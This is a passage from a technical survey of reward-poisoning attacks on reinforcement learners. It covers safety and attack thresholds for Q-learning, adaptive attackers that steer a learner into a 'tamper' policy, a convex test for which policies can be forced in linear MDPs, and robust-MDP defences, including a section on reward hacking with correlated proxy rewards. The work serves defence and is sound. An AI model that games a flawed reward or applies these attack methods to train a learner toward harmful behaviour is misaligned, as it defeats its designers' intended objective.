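The induction requires the Q-values to be stored in a table, where each update changes only one entry. In a neural network, an update for one state also changes the estimates for others, so the ordering can fail to hold. Zhang and colleagues attacked a deep Q-network trained to balance a pole on a cart. The shifts they found by reinforcement learning ruined its performance much faster than a constant shift of −1.1, but they give no safety threshold for this kind of learner.

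### Two thresholds for safety and one for attack

If every entry can move by at most Δ/(1 − γ), two entries can change order only if their true gap is at most 2Δ/(1 − γ). This gives two safe budgets:

Δ1 = (1 − γ)/2 · min over s of [Q*(s, best action) − Q*(s, second-best action)]

Δ2 = (1 − γ)/2 · max over s of [Q*(s, best action) − Q*(s, best target action)]

If the bound on reward shifts is below Δ1, the learner eventually settles on the true optimal policy. This requires every state to be safe, so Δ1 depends on the smallest gap. If the bound is below Δ2, there is a point after which the greedy policy never matches the target policy. The attacker only has to fail in one state for this to hold, so Δ2 depends on the largest gap, and the learner may still choose wrong actions in the other states.

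For the attack threshold, Zhang and colleagues build a false Q-table. They raise the target actions by Δ/(1 + γ), lower the competing actions by the same amount, and work out which rewards would produce these values. Each entry moves by at most Δ/(1 + γ), and so does the best entry of the next state, which counts γ times as much. Every reward therefore changes by at most Δ. The target actions win if 2Δ/(1 + γ) exceeds the largest gap, so the attack succeeds above

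Δ3 = (1 + γ)/2 · max over s of [Q*(s, best non-target action) − Q*(s, best target action)],

counting only states where the attacker wants something and taking a negative gap as zero. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues recover this threshold as a special case of a test for environments with linear structure.

In the two-state example, the gap is 10 − 8.1 = 1.9 in s0 and 9 − 8.1 = 0.9 in s1:

| Threshold | Value | Exact value for fixed corruption |
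|---|---|---|
| Δ1: the optimal policy is still learned | 0.045 | 0.45 |
| Δ2: the target policy is ruled out | 0.095 | 0.5 |
| Δ3: this attack certainly works | 1.805 | 0.5 |

The values 0.095 and 1.805 equal Ma and colleagues' bounds on the smallest fixed attack. Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, also study Q-learning under fixed corruption and prove that the attacker fails if the corruption is smaller than 1 − γ times the distance from Q* to the nearest table that yields the target policy. If we measure distance by the largest change to any entry, this threshold equals Δ2. Zhang and colleagues extend this guarantee to an attacker who adapts, with the same threshold.

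Δ3 is of little use in this example because a fixed corruption just above 0.5 already forces the target policy, and an adaptive attacker can also use that corruption. The open region therefore runs from 0.095 to 0.5 rather than to 1.805.

### What an attacker gains by adapting

The sandwich allows one entry to be at the top of the band while another is at the bottom. No fixed corruption of the two-state machine can produce this combination, but an attacker who changes the corruption midway can come close, so the sandwich is less wasteful than it first appears.

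With a budget of 0.2, a small learning rate and ε = 0.1, the machine learns to work under any fixed corruption of this size. The adaptive attacker starts by adding 0.2 to every reward until the entries for "work" and "tamper" are near 12 and 10.1, then subtracts 0.2 from the reward for "work" while still adding 0.2 to the rest. The machine spends nearly all its time working, so it updates "work" about 19 times as often as "tamper". The entry for "work" therefore sinks towards 8 while the entry for "tamper" hardly changes, and once it falls below the entry for "tamper", the machine starts to tamper. The attacker can repeat this forever, although each round takes longer as the learning rate shrinks.

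If exploration is rare enough, the trick works at any budget Δ above 0.095, because the value of "work" can then fall almost to 10 − 10Δ while the value of "tamper" stays near 8.1 + 10Δ. So the fixed-corruption radius of 0.5 gives no protection against spells of tampering, and the sandwich bound for that state can hardly be improved.

Keeping the full target policy in place is harder. Once "tamper" and "stay" always have the highest entries in their states, neither entry can remain above 10Δ, since no reward on that path exceeds Δ. The entry for "work" cannot remain below 10(1 − Δ), because each visit brings a reward of at least 1 − Δ and leads back to a state worth at least as much as "work". If Δ is below 0.5, the entry for "work" must therefore eventually exceed the entry for "tamper". For permanent control of this machine, an adaptive attacker needs Δ to be at least 0.5, the same as a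 fixed attacker.

Zhang and colleagues call an attack feasible if the expected number of steps on which the Q-table disagrees with the target is finite, so a successful attacker must eventually gain permanent control. Their theorems leave open the range between Δ2 and Δ3, which widens with the horizon. The ratio between the two thresholds is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), which is 19 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 199 at 0.99. The safe budget is low, but it guarantees that after some point the target policy will not appear even for a moment, whatever strategy the attacker follows.

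### The five-state chain

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the thresholds on a corridor of five states with a goal at the right end. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, reaching the goal gives 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The best policy is always to move right. The attacker's target policy differs only at the left end, where the learner keeps walking into the wall.

At the left end, the true Q-values are about 0.385 for moving right and 0.247 for moving left. This gap of 0.139 is the smallest in the corridor, and it occurs in the only state where the target policy differs from the optimal one, so Δ1 and Δ2 both equal 0.0069. Δ3 is 0.132.

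In the experiments, attacks succeeded at every budget tried, including 0.1, which is below Δ3 but more than 14 times Δ2. Success means that the learner was off target for far fewer than the 100,000 steps of the run, which doesn't show that the attacker could have kept control forever. On the rewards above, the smallest fixed corruption that makes walking into the wall tie with heading for the goal is about 0.103, and the argument from the two-state machine extends this limit to adaptive attackers. The success at 0.1 probably came from a long-lived error in the learner's Q-values. A learner that follows the target policy heads right and seldom revisits the left end, so a wrong value there can go uncorrected for a long time. The experiments also used a constant learning rate of 0.9, which the theorem's conditions exclude.

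Adaptive attacks were much faster than the fixed attack behind Δ3. With a budget of 0.2, the fixed attack left the learner off target for an average of 9,430 steps. An adaptive attack with a budget of 1 left it off target for 30.4 steps, and a version improved by reinforcement learning did so for 13. Because the budgets differ, these figures do not isolate the effect of adapting. A further experiment gave every attack a budget of 2 and varied the length of the chain from 3 to 12 states. The number of steps off target grew roughly exponentially with chain length under the best fixed attack found, and linearly under the adaptive attacks.

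The fixed attack is slow because it must wait for the learner to reach the left end of the corridor. A learner that prefers to move right gets there only through an unlikely run of random moves, and the expected wait grows exponentially with the corridor's length. The adaptive attacker uses rewards to lead the learner there, makes the target action look best, and then moves on to the next target state without undoing what the learner has already learned. The proof that this takes polynomial time requires a budget large enough that the attacker never has to trim a shift, and a number of target states that grows no faster than the logarithm of the total number of states. At a budget of 0.1, the adaptive attacks did no better than the fixed ones.

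### Enlarging the gap between good and bad actions

Since the thresholds are proportional to gaps in Q-values, Zhang and colleagues advise designers to choose rewards that make good actions much better than bad ones. The easiest way to do this is to scale up all the rewards but, as with the exact radius, that helps only if the corruption doesn't grow with them. Scaling helps against electrical noise of at most 0.05 on the wire that carries the reward, but not against an attacker who replaces a top score with a bottom one, because that change grows with the rewards.

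Penalizing the harmful action has a similar problem. Changing the reward for "tamper" from 0 to −1 widens the gap in s0 to 2.9 and raises Δ2 to 0.145. But the rewards then span a range of 2 instead of 1, so the threshold falls from 9.5% of the range to about 7.3%.

Two other changes do raise the threshold relative to the rewards. The first is shortening the horizon. In the two-state example, Δ2 equals (1 − γ²)/2, so lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.5 raises it from 0.095 to 0.375, but the learner then gives less weight to future rewards. The second is making the bad action harder to undo. The gap in s0 is only 1.9 because the machine can tamper and be back at work two steps later. If s1 had no way out, tampering would forfeit all future work, the gap would be 10, and Δ2 would reach 0.5. This would be a questionable safety measure, though, because a single mistake during exploration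 would be permanent.

### Rare corruptions of any size

The sandwich depends on the limit on each separate reward. Maity and Mitra (2024) prove in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* that ordinary Q-learning can end up arbitrarily far from Q* if an attacker may change even a small fraction of rewards without limit. In their example, one action has a reward of d and another has a reward of −d. Suppose d is 1 and, on a random 1% of steps, the attacker shows −100 for the good action and 100 for the bad one. The average rewards become −0.01 and 0.01, so the learner, which converges to the optimum for the averages, picks the wrong action.

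A modified learner can tolerate corrupted rewards. The same researchers' *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) gives the first such guarantee for a learner that sees one state-action pair at a time, and proves that no method can avoid an error of order √p, where p is the probability of corruption. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, achieve the best possible dependence on p. Their learner collects rewards in batches, clips extreme values before averaging, and updates its table once per batch. When the attacker corrupts only rewards, the remaining error is of order √p/(1 − γ), however large the false rewards are. This model assumes that the attacker chooses the false values but that corruption occurs at random times.

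Any bound on the error of a Q-table gives a safety threshold by the half-gap argument above. If every entry is within e of its true value and some state has a gap of more than 2e between the best action and the target action, the learner cannot adopt the target policy. Maity and Mitra leave the constants in their bounds unspecified, so the bounds show how the safe level of corruption scales but don't give its value for a particular machine. Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023), in *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, prove a weaker guarantee for a defender who faces an adaptive attacker over T rounds. They show that the defender's total shortfall, compared with always using the best setting of the defence, is at most an amount that grows with the square root of T. The learner could still adopt the target policy in some rounds even if the average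 shortfall is small.

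## Environments with linear structure: a test for which policies can be forced

The thresholds for Q-learning limit the size of each change to a reward, not the total change. In the two-state example, an attack could stop adding to the total once the learner had adopted the target policy, but for some environments and target policies, no attack can do this.

*Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studies learners that train in T fixed-length episodes. The attacker may change a reward only when the learner departs from the target policy. The paper proves that if the false rewards can take any value, the attacker can force any target policy on any learner that learns at the best possible rate, and the total change to the rewards grows only like the square root of T. If the false rewards must stay between 0 and 1, as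 the true ones do, there are target policies that the attacker cannot force.

Their counterexample has two states, which we can call A and B, and episodes of two steps. "Stay" keeps the learner where it is, and "switch" takes it to the other state:

| State | Reward for "stay" | Reward for "switch" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 1 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 |

The target policy always stays, so starting from A it earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A learner could instead switch to B and then stay there. The attacker can cut the reward for switching to 0 but no lower, and may not change the 0.6 reward for staying at B, because staying is the target action. Switching to B and staying there therefore earns at least 0.6, so the target policy never looks best.

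The ban on changing rewards for target actions matters a great deal here. If the attacker reported a reward of 0 for every switch and lowered the second-step reward for staying in B to 0.49, the target policy would win. But a learner that follows the target policy collects that lowered reward in every episode that starts in B, and each time the attacker has to change the reward by 0.11. If half of one million episodes start in B, these changes add up to 55,000, and the total keeps growing in proportion to the length of training. If every episode starts in A, a learner that has settled on always staying never reaches B, so the false reward there adds nothing more to the total. Rangi and colleagues forbid the change in both cases.

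A designer can therefore gain real protection by rejecting rewards outside the normal range. But Rangi and colleagues show that an attacker who can replace the learner's actions as well as corrupt its rewards can again force any target policy, with total manipulation of order √T.

### How shared features limit an attacker

In that example the attacker cannot lower rewards far enough because they have a minimum value. A different obstacle appears when the learner treats the rewards of different actions as related. Wang, Xu and Wang (2021) discovered it in bandits, in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* A bandit is a decision problem with a single state, where the learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms. In a linear bandit, each arm has a known list of numbers, its features, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights are unknown and the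 same for all arms.

Their example has three arms with features (0, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 2). The true weights are (1, 1), so the arms earn 1, 3 and 1. The attacker wants the learner to pick the first arm almost always, so changing that arm's reward would mean corrupting almost every round. Leaving it at 1 fixes the second weight at 1. If the attacker makes the first weight look like w, the other two arms appear to earn 2 + w and 2 − w. At least one of these is 2 or more, so that arm looks better than the first. Without the third arm the attack would be easy, since a first weight of −2 makes the second arm appear to earn 0.

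In an ordinary bandit the arms share no features, so the attacker can lower each arm's reward separately. Wang and colleagues derive from their theory that such a bandit is always attackable. They conclude that robustness can come from the environment as well as from the algorithm. In the three-arm example, even LinUCB, a standard algorithm with no special defence, resists every attack whose total reward corruption grows more slowly than the number of training rounds.

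### The convex program

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend this idea to MDPs, where an action also affects which states come next. In a linear MDP, each state-action pair has a feature vector φ(s, a) of d numbers, with length at most one, and at each step h of an episode

r_h(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ_h

P_h(s′ | s, a) = Σ_i φ_i(s, a) · P_h,i(s′).

In an environment with linear structure, the reward for a state-action pair is a weighted sum of the pair's d features, with weights θ_h. The distribution of the next state is a mixture of d fixed distributions, with the features as mixing weights. Q-values are therefore also weighted sums of the features. An ordinary reward table is the special case in which every state-action pair has its own feature. The features can be complicated functions of the state, such as the output of a neural network.

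A learner's regret is how much less total return it earns over T episodes than the best policy would. A no-regret learner has regret that grows more slowly than T, so its average shortfall per episode tends to zero. In the test, an attack counts as small if the total change it makes to the rewards also grows more slowly than T. For example, a total change of √T is 100 over 10,000 episodes and 1,000 over a million, so the average per episode falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

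An environment is attackable for π† if, against every no-regret learner, some cheap attack makes the learner follow π† in all but a vanishing share of episodes, with high probability once T is large enough. To decide whether this is so, the test looks for false weights θ†_h that give the largest margin ε under three conditions. The first is

Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s, a) + ε

for every step, every state that π† visits at that step, and every action a other than the target action. Here Q† is the Q-value under the false weights. This makes the target action look better than every alternative by at least ε. The second condition is

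φ(s, π†(s)) · θ†_h = φ(s, π†(s)) · θ_h

for the same steps and states. It leaves the rewards along the target policy's path unchanged, so the attacker pays nothing while the learner follows π†. The third condition, ‖θ†_h‖ ≤ √d, limits the size of the false weights to what the definition of a linear MDP allows for the true ones.

As in the exact test for a fixed corruption, Q† is linear in the unknowns, so the program is convex and standard solvers find the largest margin, ε*. The theorem is that the environment is attackable for π† if and only if ε* is positive.

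For the example with states A and B, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues report a margin of −0.1, the 0.5 from staying minus the 0.6 from the detour. This value requires that episodes can start in either state and that false rewards stay between 0 and 1. The third condition alone does not keep rewards in that range. With one feature per pair, d is 4 and the weights can have length up to 2, so an attacker could show −1 for both switches and achieve a margin of 0.9. A designer who relies on a range limit has to add it to the program.

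### Both directions of the proof

Suppose first that ε* is positive. The attacker leaves the reward unchanged when the learner takes the target action in a state that π† visits, and otherwise replaces it with the reward given by the false weights. By the second condition, the unchanged rewards also fit the false weights, so the learner faces one consistent MDP in which π† looks best by at least ε*. Each episode in which the learner departs from π† adds at least ε* to its regret, so the number of such episodes is at most the regret divided by ε*. For example, if ε* is 0.1 and the regret is 1,000 over a million episodes, the learner departs from π† in at most 10,000 episodes, or 1%. The attacker changes rewards only in those episodes, and each change is bounded. The argument assumes only that the learner has low regret, so the better a learner is at finding the best policy, the less corruption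 an attacker needs to steer it.

A positive margin can overstate the danger, which is the less harmful kind of error for a safety test. The program calculates the value of departing from π† by assuming that the learner returns to π† afterwards, even in states that π† never visits and where nothing makes π† look best. If shared features keep some other action attractive in those states, the learner may prefer to depart from π†.

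The other direction requires a no-regret learner that a small amount of reward corruption cannot force into the target policy. The proof uses LSVI-UCB (least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds), a standard algorithm for linear MDPs. It estimates the weights of the Q-values by regression on all its data, adds a bonus for state-action pairs whose estimates are uncertain, and takes the action with the highest sum.

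Suppose that ε* is negative but that an attack whose total corruption grows more slowly than T still keeps this learner on π† in nearly all episodes. The learner then visits every pair on the target path a number of times proportional to T, so the average effect of the corruption on those pairs vanishes and the learner's estimates for them approach the true values. The proof establishes this for the last step of an episode and works backwards, since each Q-value depends on those of the next step. The attacker keeps a lasting influence only over directions in feature space that the target path does not cover.

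The learner picks the target action only when that action's estimate plus bonus is at least as high as any other's. The bonus on the target path fades as data accumulate. If the attack succeeded, the learner's estimates would therefore yield, in the limit, false weights that satisfy all three conditions with a margin of at least zero. But the best possible margin is negative, so the attack cannot exist.

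The proof has to keep the learner's weights small to satisfy the third condition. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues do this by strengthening the regularisation, the term in the regression that pulls weights towards zero. This term is constant in the original algorithm but grows like the square root of the number of episodes in their version. They prove that regret then grows no faster than about T to the power 3/4, so the modified algorithm is still a no-regret learner. The guarantee covers this modified version, although the paper presents it as a result about the ordinary algorithm.

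The contradiction disappears when ε* is exactly zero. In that case, the paper rules out only attacks that use fixed false weights, as the program describes. Wang and colleagues gave a stronger argument for bandits. They proved that LinUCB's bonus for neglected arms shrinks more slowly than its bonus for the target arm, so an attack that uses little corruption would have to make the target arm win by a strictly positive amount.

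The two-state machine from the earlier sections lies on this boundary if it runs in episodes and false rewards must stay between 0 and 1. An attacker can cut the reward for "work" to 0, but tampering and staying also earn 0, so the best margin is 0. The test would classify the machine as robust, though a cautious certificate would not. If the true reward for tampering and staying were 0.01, the margin would be positive and an attack could succeed with little corruption.

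### What "robust" leaves open

In this theory, "robust" means that a successful attack requires total corruption proportional to the length of training, T. For example, the attack on states A and B succeeds by corrupting rewards by 0.11 in every episode that starts in B, and an attacker with enough money or access can keep this up. Accidental errors may also exceed the budget. A faulty sensor that misreports 1% of rewards by a fixed amount produces a total error proportional to T, even if the error looks small on any single day. The Q-learning thresholds do cover errors that never stop, provided each one is small enough.

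The theorem also compares only growth rates, so it gives no certified radius. For training that lasts 20,000 episodes, it does not specify how much total change to the rewards is safe. It does not rule out an attack that makes the learner follow π† in, say, a tenth of all episodes with only a small total change, because an attack counts as successful only if the share of episodes that depart from π† shrinks to zero. The guarantee is therefore too weak where even one episode of harmful behaviour is unacceptable.

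"Attackable" means that every no-regret learner is vulnerable, so "robust" means only that at least one is not. The proof provides one such learner, but it guarantees nothing for a designer who trains with a different algorithm.

For a class of harmful policies, the program works if the class is defined by a list of permitted actions for each state and all its policies visit the same states. Otherwise, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues need a separate program for each policy. In their example, two target policies take different first actions. The attacker finds false weights that would force the first target, but under those weights the second target's first action looks even better. That action leads to a state the first target never visits, where no false weights can make the learner follow the second target, so the attack fails. Solving a separate program for each policy avoids this problem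 if the list of policies is short.

So far the attacker has known the environment exactly, but Wang and colleagues show that in linear bandits the attacker can succeed without this knowledge. Their attacker first uses large corruptions to make the target arm look best, observes that arm's true rewards, and then switches to the attack that needs less corruption. Against LinUCB, the total corruption grows roughly as T to the power 3/4. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues obtain the same rate for linear MDPs, under several further assumptions about the learner and the data. *Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) studies learners that choose whole sets of arms, such as the links of a network route. It also requires the total corruption to be polynomial in the number of arms. By that standard, however, it constructs a case where only an attacker who knows the environment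 in advance can succeed.

### The claimed link to the Q-learning threshold

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues remark that their program recovers Δ3, the level above which Zhang and colleagues guarantee a successful attack on Q-learning. They replace the limit on the weights with a limit of Δ on each change to a reward, and give the best margin as

ε* = 2(Δ − Δ3) / (1 + γ).

If this were the best margin, the program would classify the target as robust at every Δ below Δ3. But Zhang and colleagues' attacks succeeded below Δ3 in the five-state corridor, and they take this as a sign that their thresholds are not tight. The smallest fixed corruption that works there is also below Δ3.

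The error is clearer in the two-state machine, where Δ3 is 1.805, so the formula gives a margin of −0.74 for Δ = 1.1. But an attacker with this budget can show −0.1 for "work" and "return" and leave the other rewards unchanged. The target policy then earns 0, every alternative earns less, and the margin is 0.1.

The formula gives the margin that Zhang and colleagues' construction achieves. Other attacks can do better, so budgets below Δ3 are not necessarily safe. The derivation in the later paper does not rule out such attacks. It reaches an upper limit on the margin with 1 − γ in one denominator, but the paper then states the formula with 1 + γ there. The construction also generally changes rewards on the target path, so the attacker must keep changing rewards for as long as training lasts, which the program's second condition forbids.

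### Tests on learned representations

Few real tasks come with features that make them exactly linear. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues therefore used contrastive representation learning to train neural networks to find features under which a simulated task's rewards and transitions are approximately linear. The training is random, so each run produces different features, and the program may classify the resulting environment differently. For each task, they repeated the training, stopping some runs early, until the program had classified 100 environments as vulnerable and 100 as robust.

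The main tasks were Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot that should run forwards, MountainCar, a car that should climb a hill, and Pendulum, a rod that should balance upright. The researchers obtained each target policy by training on a modified reward, for example one that favours running backwards. They then attacked a learner, with full knowledge of the learned representation, for up to 20,000 episodes:

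| Task | Sign that the attack reached its goal | Attack reached its goal when predicted vulnerable | Attack failed when predicted robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | Average speed is backwards | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | Average position is towards the wrong hill | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | Average angle is within 5° of 90° | 97% | 93% |

As a second measure, the researchers fitted a straight line to the total change over the first 500 time steps and checked whether the later total fell below it. The total fell below the line in all of the cases predicted to be vulnerable and stayed at or above it in 92% to 95% of those predicted to be robust.

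The program predicts well, but it does not certify the simulated tasks, because a certificate has to hold every time. In 7 to 12 of every 100 cases predicted robust, the learner ended up with the behaviour the attacker wanted. Some of these may be measurement flukes, since a car that spends slightly more time on the wrong side of its starting point counts as captured. The theorem applies to an exactly linear MDP, and the learned features only approximate the task, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues state that the guarantee may not carry over to the original environment. The same simulated robot appears in both groups, so the verdict applies to a representation of the task rather than the task itself.

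The failed attacks are also weaker evidence than they appear from the percentages, because the researchers built each attack from the program's solution. When the program finds no false weights that make the target policy look best, an attack based on that solution is likely to fail, even if another attack would succeed.

An experiment on artificial linear MDPs with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 features tested whether random noise in the inputs changed the sign of the margin ε*. With the strongest noise on the reward weights, the sign stayed the same in at least 98% of cases where the margin had been more than 0.1 from zero, but in only 60% of cases closer to zero. Noise in the transition probabilities never flipped the sign. Noise in the features often did, even at low levels, and in the robot tasks the neural network has to learn the features. Proving the prediction would require a bound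 on the error in those features and a margin negative enough that this error could not change its sign.

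## Guaranteeing the return instead: robust MDPs and defence after an attack

The certificates so far apply to learners that treat observed rewards as true, and prove that bounded corruption cannot make such a learner adopt π†. A designer can instead build a learner that allows for corruption by choosing the policy with the highest worst-case return over all the true rewards that could underlie the observed one. The proof then guarantees that this policy earns at least a stated return under every reward in that set. This does not rule out π†, which is sometimes the policy the learner chooses.

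### Planning for the worst reward in a set

If the observed reward R̂ is within some budget of the true reward R, then R is within the same budget of R̂. A learner that knows the budget can therefore draw a set of possible true rewards around the table it sees. Researchers call this an uncertainty set, and an MDP with such a set is a robust MDP. With D again the set of all occupancy measures, the learner solves

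max over d in D of min over R in the set of ⟨R, d⟩.

The value of this problem is the guaranteed return.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a minimal example with one state and two actions. Either the first action earns 1 and the second 0, or the reverse. Choosing each action half the time guarantees 0.5, which is the best possible, while committing to one action guarantees only 0. A learner that could see its true rewards would know after one try which action earns 1, and with a discount factor of 0.9 it would earn a scaled return of 0.95. A learner with corrupted rewards can't do this because it can't trust the rewards it receives.

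If the set is convex, closed and bounded, the maximum and the minimum can be swapped without changing the result. *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot, Derman and colleagues, 2023) proves this as a lemma. As in the exact test for π†, the swap works because the return is linear in R and linear in d. The set therefore contains a reward table under which even the optimal policy earns no more than the best guarantee, which proves that no policy has a better guarantee. In the example, once the set includes mixtures of the two tables, that table gives 0.5 to both actions.

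Uncertain rewards are much easier to handle than uncertain transitions. The return is not linear in the transition probabilities, and *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the general problem with uncertain transitions is strongly NP-hard. Grand-Clément shows that if the transitions are known and linear inequalities describe the reward set, a linear program finds the best policy.

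### One budget per state, or one for the whole table

An uncertainty set is rectangular if each state has its own corruption budget, and coupled if all states share one budget.

For rectangular sets, Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, prove that reward uncertainty is the same thing as a penalty on the policy. Suppose the corruption in state s is a list of changes, one per action, with Euclidean size at most α. The policy chooses action a with probability π(a | s), so the changes c(a) alter its expected reward in that state by

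Σ_a π(a | s) · c(a).

This sum is lowest when the changes point in the opposite direction to the list of probabilities. It then equals −α‖π_s‖, where ‖π_s‖ is the Euclidean length of that list. Each state has its own budget, so we can work out the worst case one state at a time. The robust value of a policy therefore satisfies the ordinary value equation with α‖π_s‖ subtracted in every state. The length is 1 for a policy that always takes the same action and 1/2 for one that chooses evenly among four actions, so randomising reduces the penalty.

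The practical benefit of the penalty is speed, because a formula replaces the minimisation problem that an ordinary robust planner solves at every update. In Derman and colleagues' test on a grid of 25 cells, with both rewards and transitions uncertain, full planning took 0.03 seconds with the penalty and 119 seconds without it. A longer paper, *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023), adds a version of Q-learning with a convergence proof, and a variant for neural networks.

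The 2021 paper also gives the reward sets that correspond to the KL penalty and to the entropy bonus, a training term that favours randomness. Those sets change with the policy, so the equivalence doesn't give a fixed corruption budget for either term.

Gadot and colleagues treat coupled sets. The calculation is the same, except that the occupancy measure of the whole policy takes the place of the action probabilities in one state. If the changes to the whole table have Euclidean size at most α, the worst true reward is

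R(s, a) = R̂(s, a) − α · d(s, a) / ‖d‖

and the guaranteed return is ⟨R̂, d⟩ − α‖d‖. The worst case removes most reward where the policy spends most time. Other budgets lead to other penalties:

| What the budget limits | Penalty on the scaled return |
|---|---|
| Each reward, by Δ | Δ, the same for every policy |
| Euclidean size in each state, by α | α times the average of ‖π_s‖ over the time spent in each state |
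| Euclidean size over the whole table, by α | α‖d‖ |
| Total size over the whole table, by α | α times the largest share in d |

The usual way to solve a robust MDP is to update one state at a time, assuming the worst rewards for that state. Gadot and colleagues prove that on a coupled set this method instead solves the problem for the smallest rectangular set that contains the coupled one, as if the adversary could spend the full budget in every state at once. In an MDP with 100 states, that allows corruption ten times as large in Euclidean norm.

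Their own method computes the current policy's occupancy measure, applies the worst-case formula, improves the policy a little on the resulting rewards, and repeats. The gap to the best guarantee shrinks in proportion to one over the number of rounds. They tested policies on 1,000 random draws of the rewards around the observed table, with correlated errors, and compared the average return over the worst 5% of draws. The coupled method did better than the rectangular one, and its performance dropped less when the designer misjudged the radius.

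When the budget is shared, the best policy can depend on where the learner starts. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, all rewards depend on one unknown number t between 0 and 1, and only the first step counts. The best action in the first state gives a reward of 1 − t. In the second state, a safe action gives 0 and a risky one gives 2t − 1. A learner that starts in the second state should play safe. If it starts in either state with equal probability, it should take the risky action half the time in the second state, because a low t reduces the risky action's reward but increases the reward in the first state. This raises the guaranteed return from 0 to 0.25.

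### When robust planning selects the harmful policy

In the first row of the table, the budget lets each reward change by at most the same Δ, so every policy loses exactly Δ in the worst case. The robust policy is therefore the best policy for the observed rewards, and the worst-case calculation gives the learner no extra defence.

Suppose the observed rewards in the two-state machine are 0.45 for "work", 0.5 for both "tamper" and "stay", and 0 for "return". The true reward is 1 for "work" and 0 for the other actions, so the largest change is 0.55. Given this budget, a robust planner can guarantee 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.1 for working and 0.5 − 0.55 = −0.05 for tampering and staying, so it picks π†. The guarantee of at least −0.05 is correct, since π† actually earns 0.

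Robust planning helps when the designer knows that some rewards are more reliable than others. Suppose the reward for "work" can be wrong by at most 0.1 and the others by up to 1. An attacker shows 0.9 for "work" and 1 for "tamper" and "stay". A learner that takes these rewards at face value adopts π†. A robust learner first subtracts each reward's budget, which leaves 0.8 for "work" and at most 0 for everything else, so it always chooses "work". Its guaranteed return is 0.8 and its true return is 1. The robust learner uses ordinary planning on the reduced rewards, so it needs no new algorithm.

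### Rewards that only correlate with the true one

Reward hacking occurs when a learner scores well on a flawed reward and badly on the intended one. A designer worried about it may have no limit on the size of the reward errors. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) instead assume that the observed reward, the proxy, has a known correlation c with the true reward on the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Their learner maximises its return under the worst reward that has this correlation with the proxy.

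The worst case has a closed form, and its derivation is short. Rescale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and write P for the rescaled proxy. The true reward is then

c · P + √(1 − c²) · Z,

where Z also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with P. Only Z is unknown. How much a policy can lose through Z depends on how far its occupancy measure d is from the reference's, d₀. The usual measure of that distance is the chi-squared divergence χ², the sum of (d − d₀)²/d₀ over all state-action pairs. The part of the difference that lies along P cannot hurt through Z, so we subtract it. The result is

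true improvement over the reference ≥ c · E[P] − √(1 − c²) · √(χ² − E[P]²),

in standard deviations of the true reward, with E[P] the policy's average rescaled proxy reward.

A simple example has one state, three actions with proxy scores 0, 1 and 2, and a reference policy that picks each action equally often. Always taking the top action gives E[P] = 1.22 and χ² = 2. Its guaranteed improvement is exactly 0 if c is 0.5 and −0.31 if c is 0.3, so in the second case the top action may be worse than choosing at random. At c = 0.5, the robust policy takes the top action two-thirds of the time and the middle one otherwise, which guarantees an improvement of 0.41.

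The bound applies only to policies that stay on state-action pairs the reference policy visits. Elsewhere the correlation does not constrain the true reward, which could be arbitrarily low. If the reference policy always works rather than tampers, the bound covers no policy that ever tampers. In five simulated environments, Liu and colleagues' learners had better worst-case returns than an earlier method that penalises distance from the reference policy. Those worst-case returns rest on estimated occupancy measures, and Liu and colleagues stress that robustness depends on accurate estimates. The theorem also takes the correlation c as given, but nobody can measure it because the true reward has not been written down.

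### Reasoning backwards from the attack

The sets considered so far surround the observed reward evenly, but a learner that knows how the attacker behaves can narrow the set. Banihashem and colleagues assume that the attacker made the smallest change, in Euclidean norm, that makes π† beat every other deterministic policy by a margin ε. The learner sees only the corrupted table, but it can identify π† as the best policy on that table and keep only the true rewards that would have led this attacker to produce it.

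The answer is the combination of occupancy differences mentioned with the exact test, and it follows from the optimality conditions of the attacker's problem. As before, d† is the occupancy measure of π†, and dₙ is that of a neighbour, which differs from π† in one state. The attacker minimises ½‖R̂ − R‖² subject to

⟨R̂, dₙ − d†⟩ ≤ −ε for every neighbour n.

At the minimum, the gradient of the cost plus a weighted sum of the gradients of the constraints must be zero. With weights λₙ ≥ 0, this gives

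R = R̂ + Σₙ λₙ (dₙ − d†).

A weight can be positive only if its constraint is tight, meaning that the neighbour scores exactly ε below π†. If the gap were larger, the attacker could have changed the reward less. The problem is convex, so these conditions are both necessary and sufficient, and the formula describes exactly the possible true rewards. The learner knows everything in the formula except the weights.

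The true return of a policy with occupancy measure d is therefore

⟨R, d⟩ = ⟨R̂, d⟩ + Σₙ λₙ ⟨dₙ − d†, d⟩.

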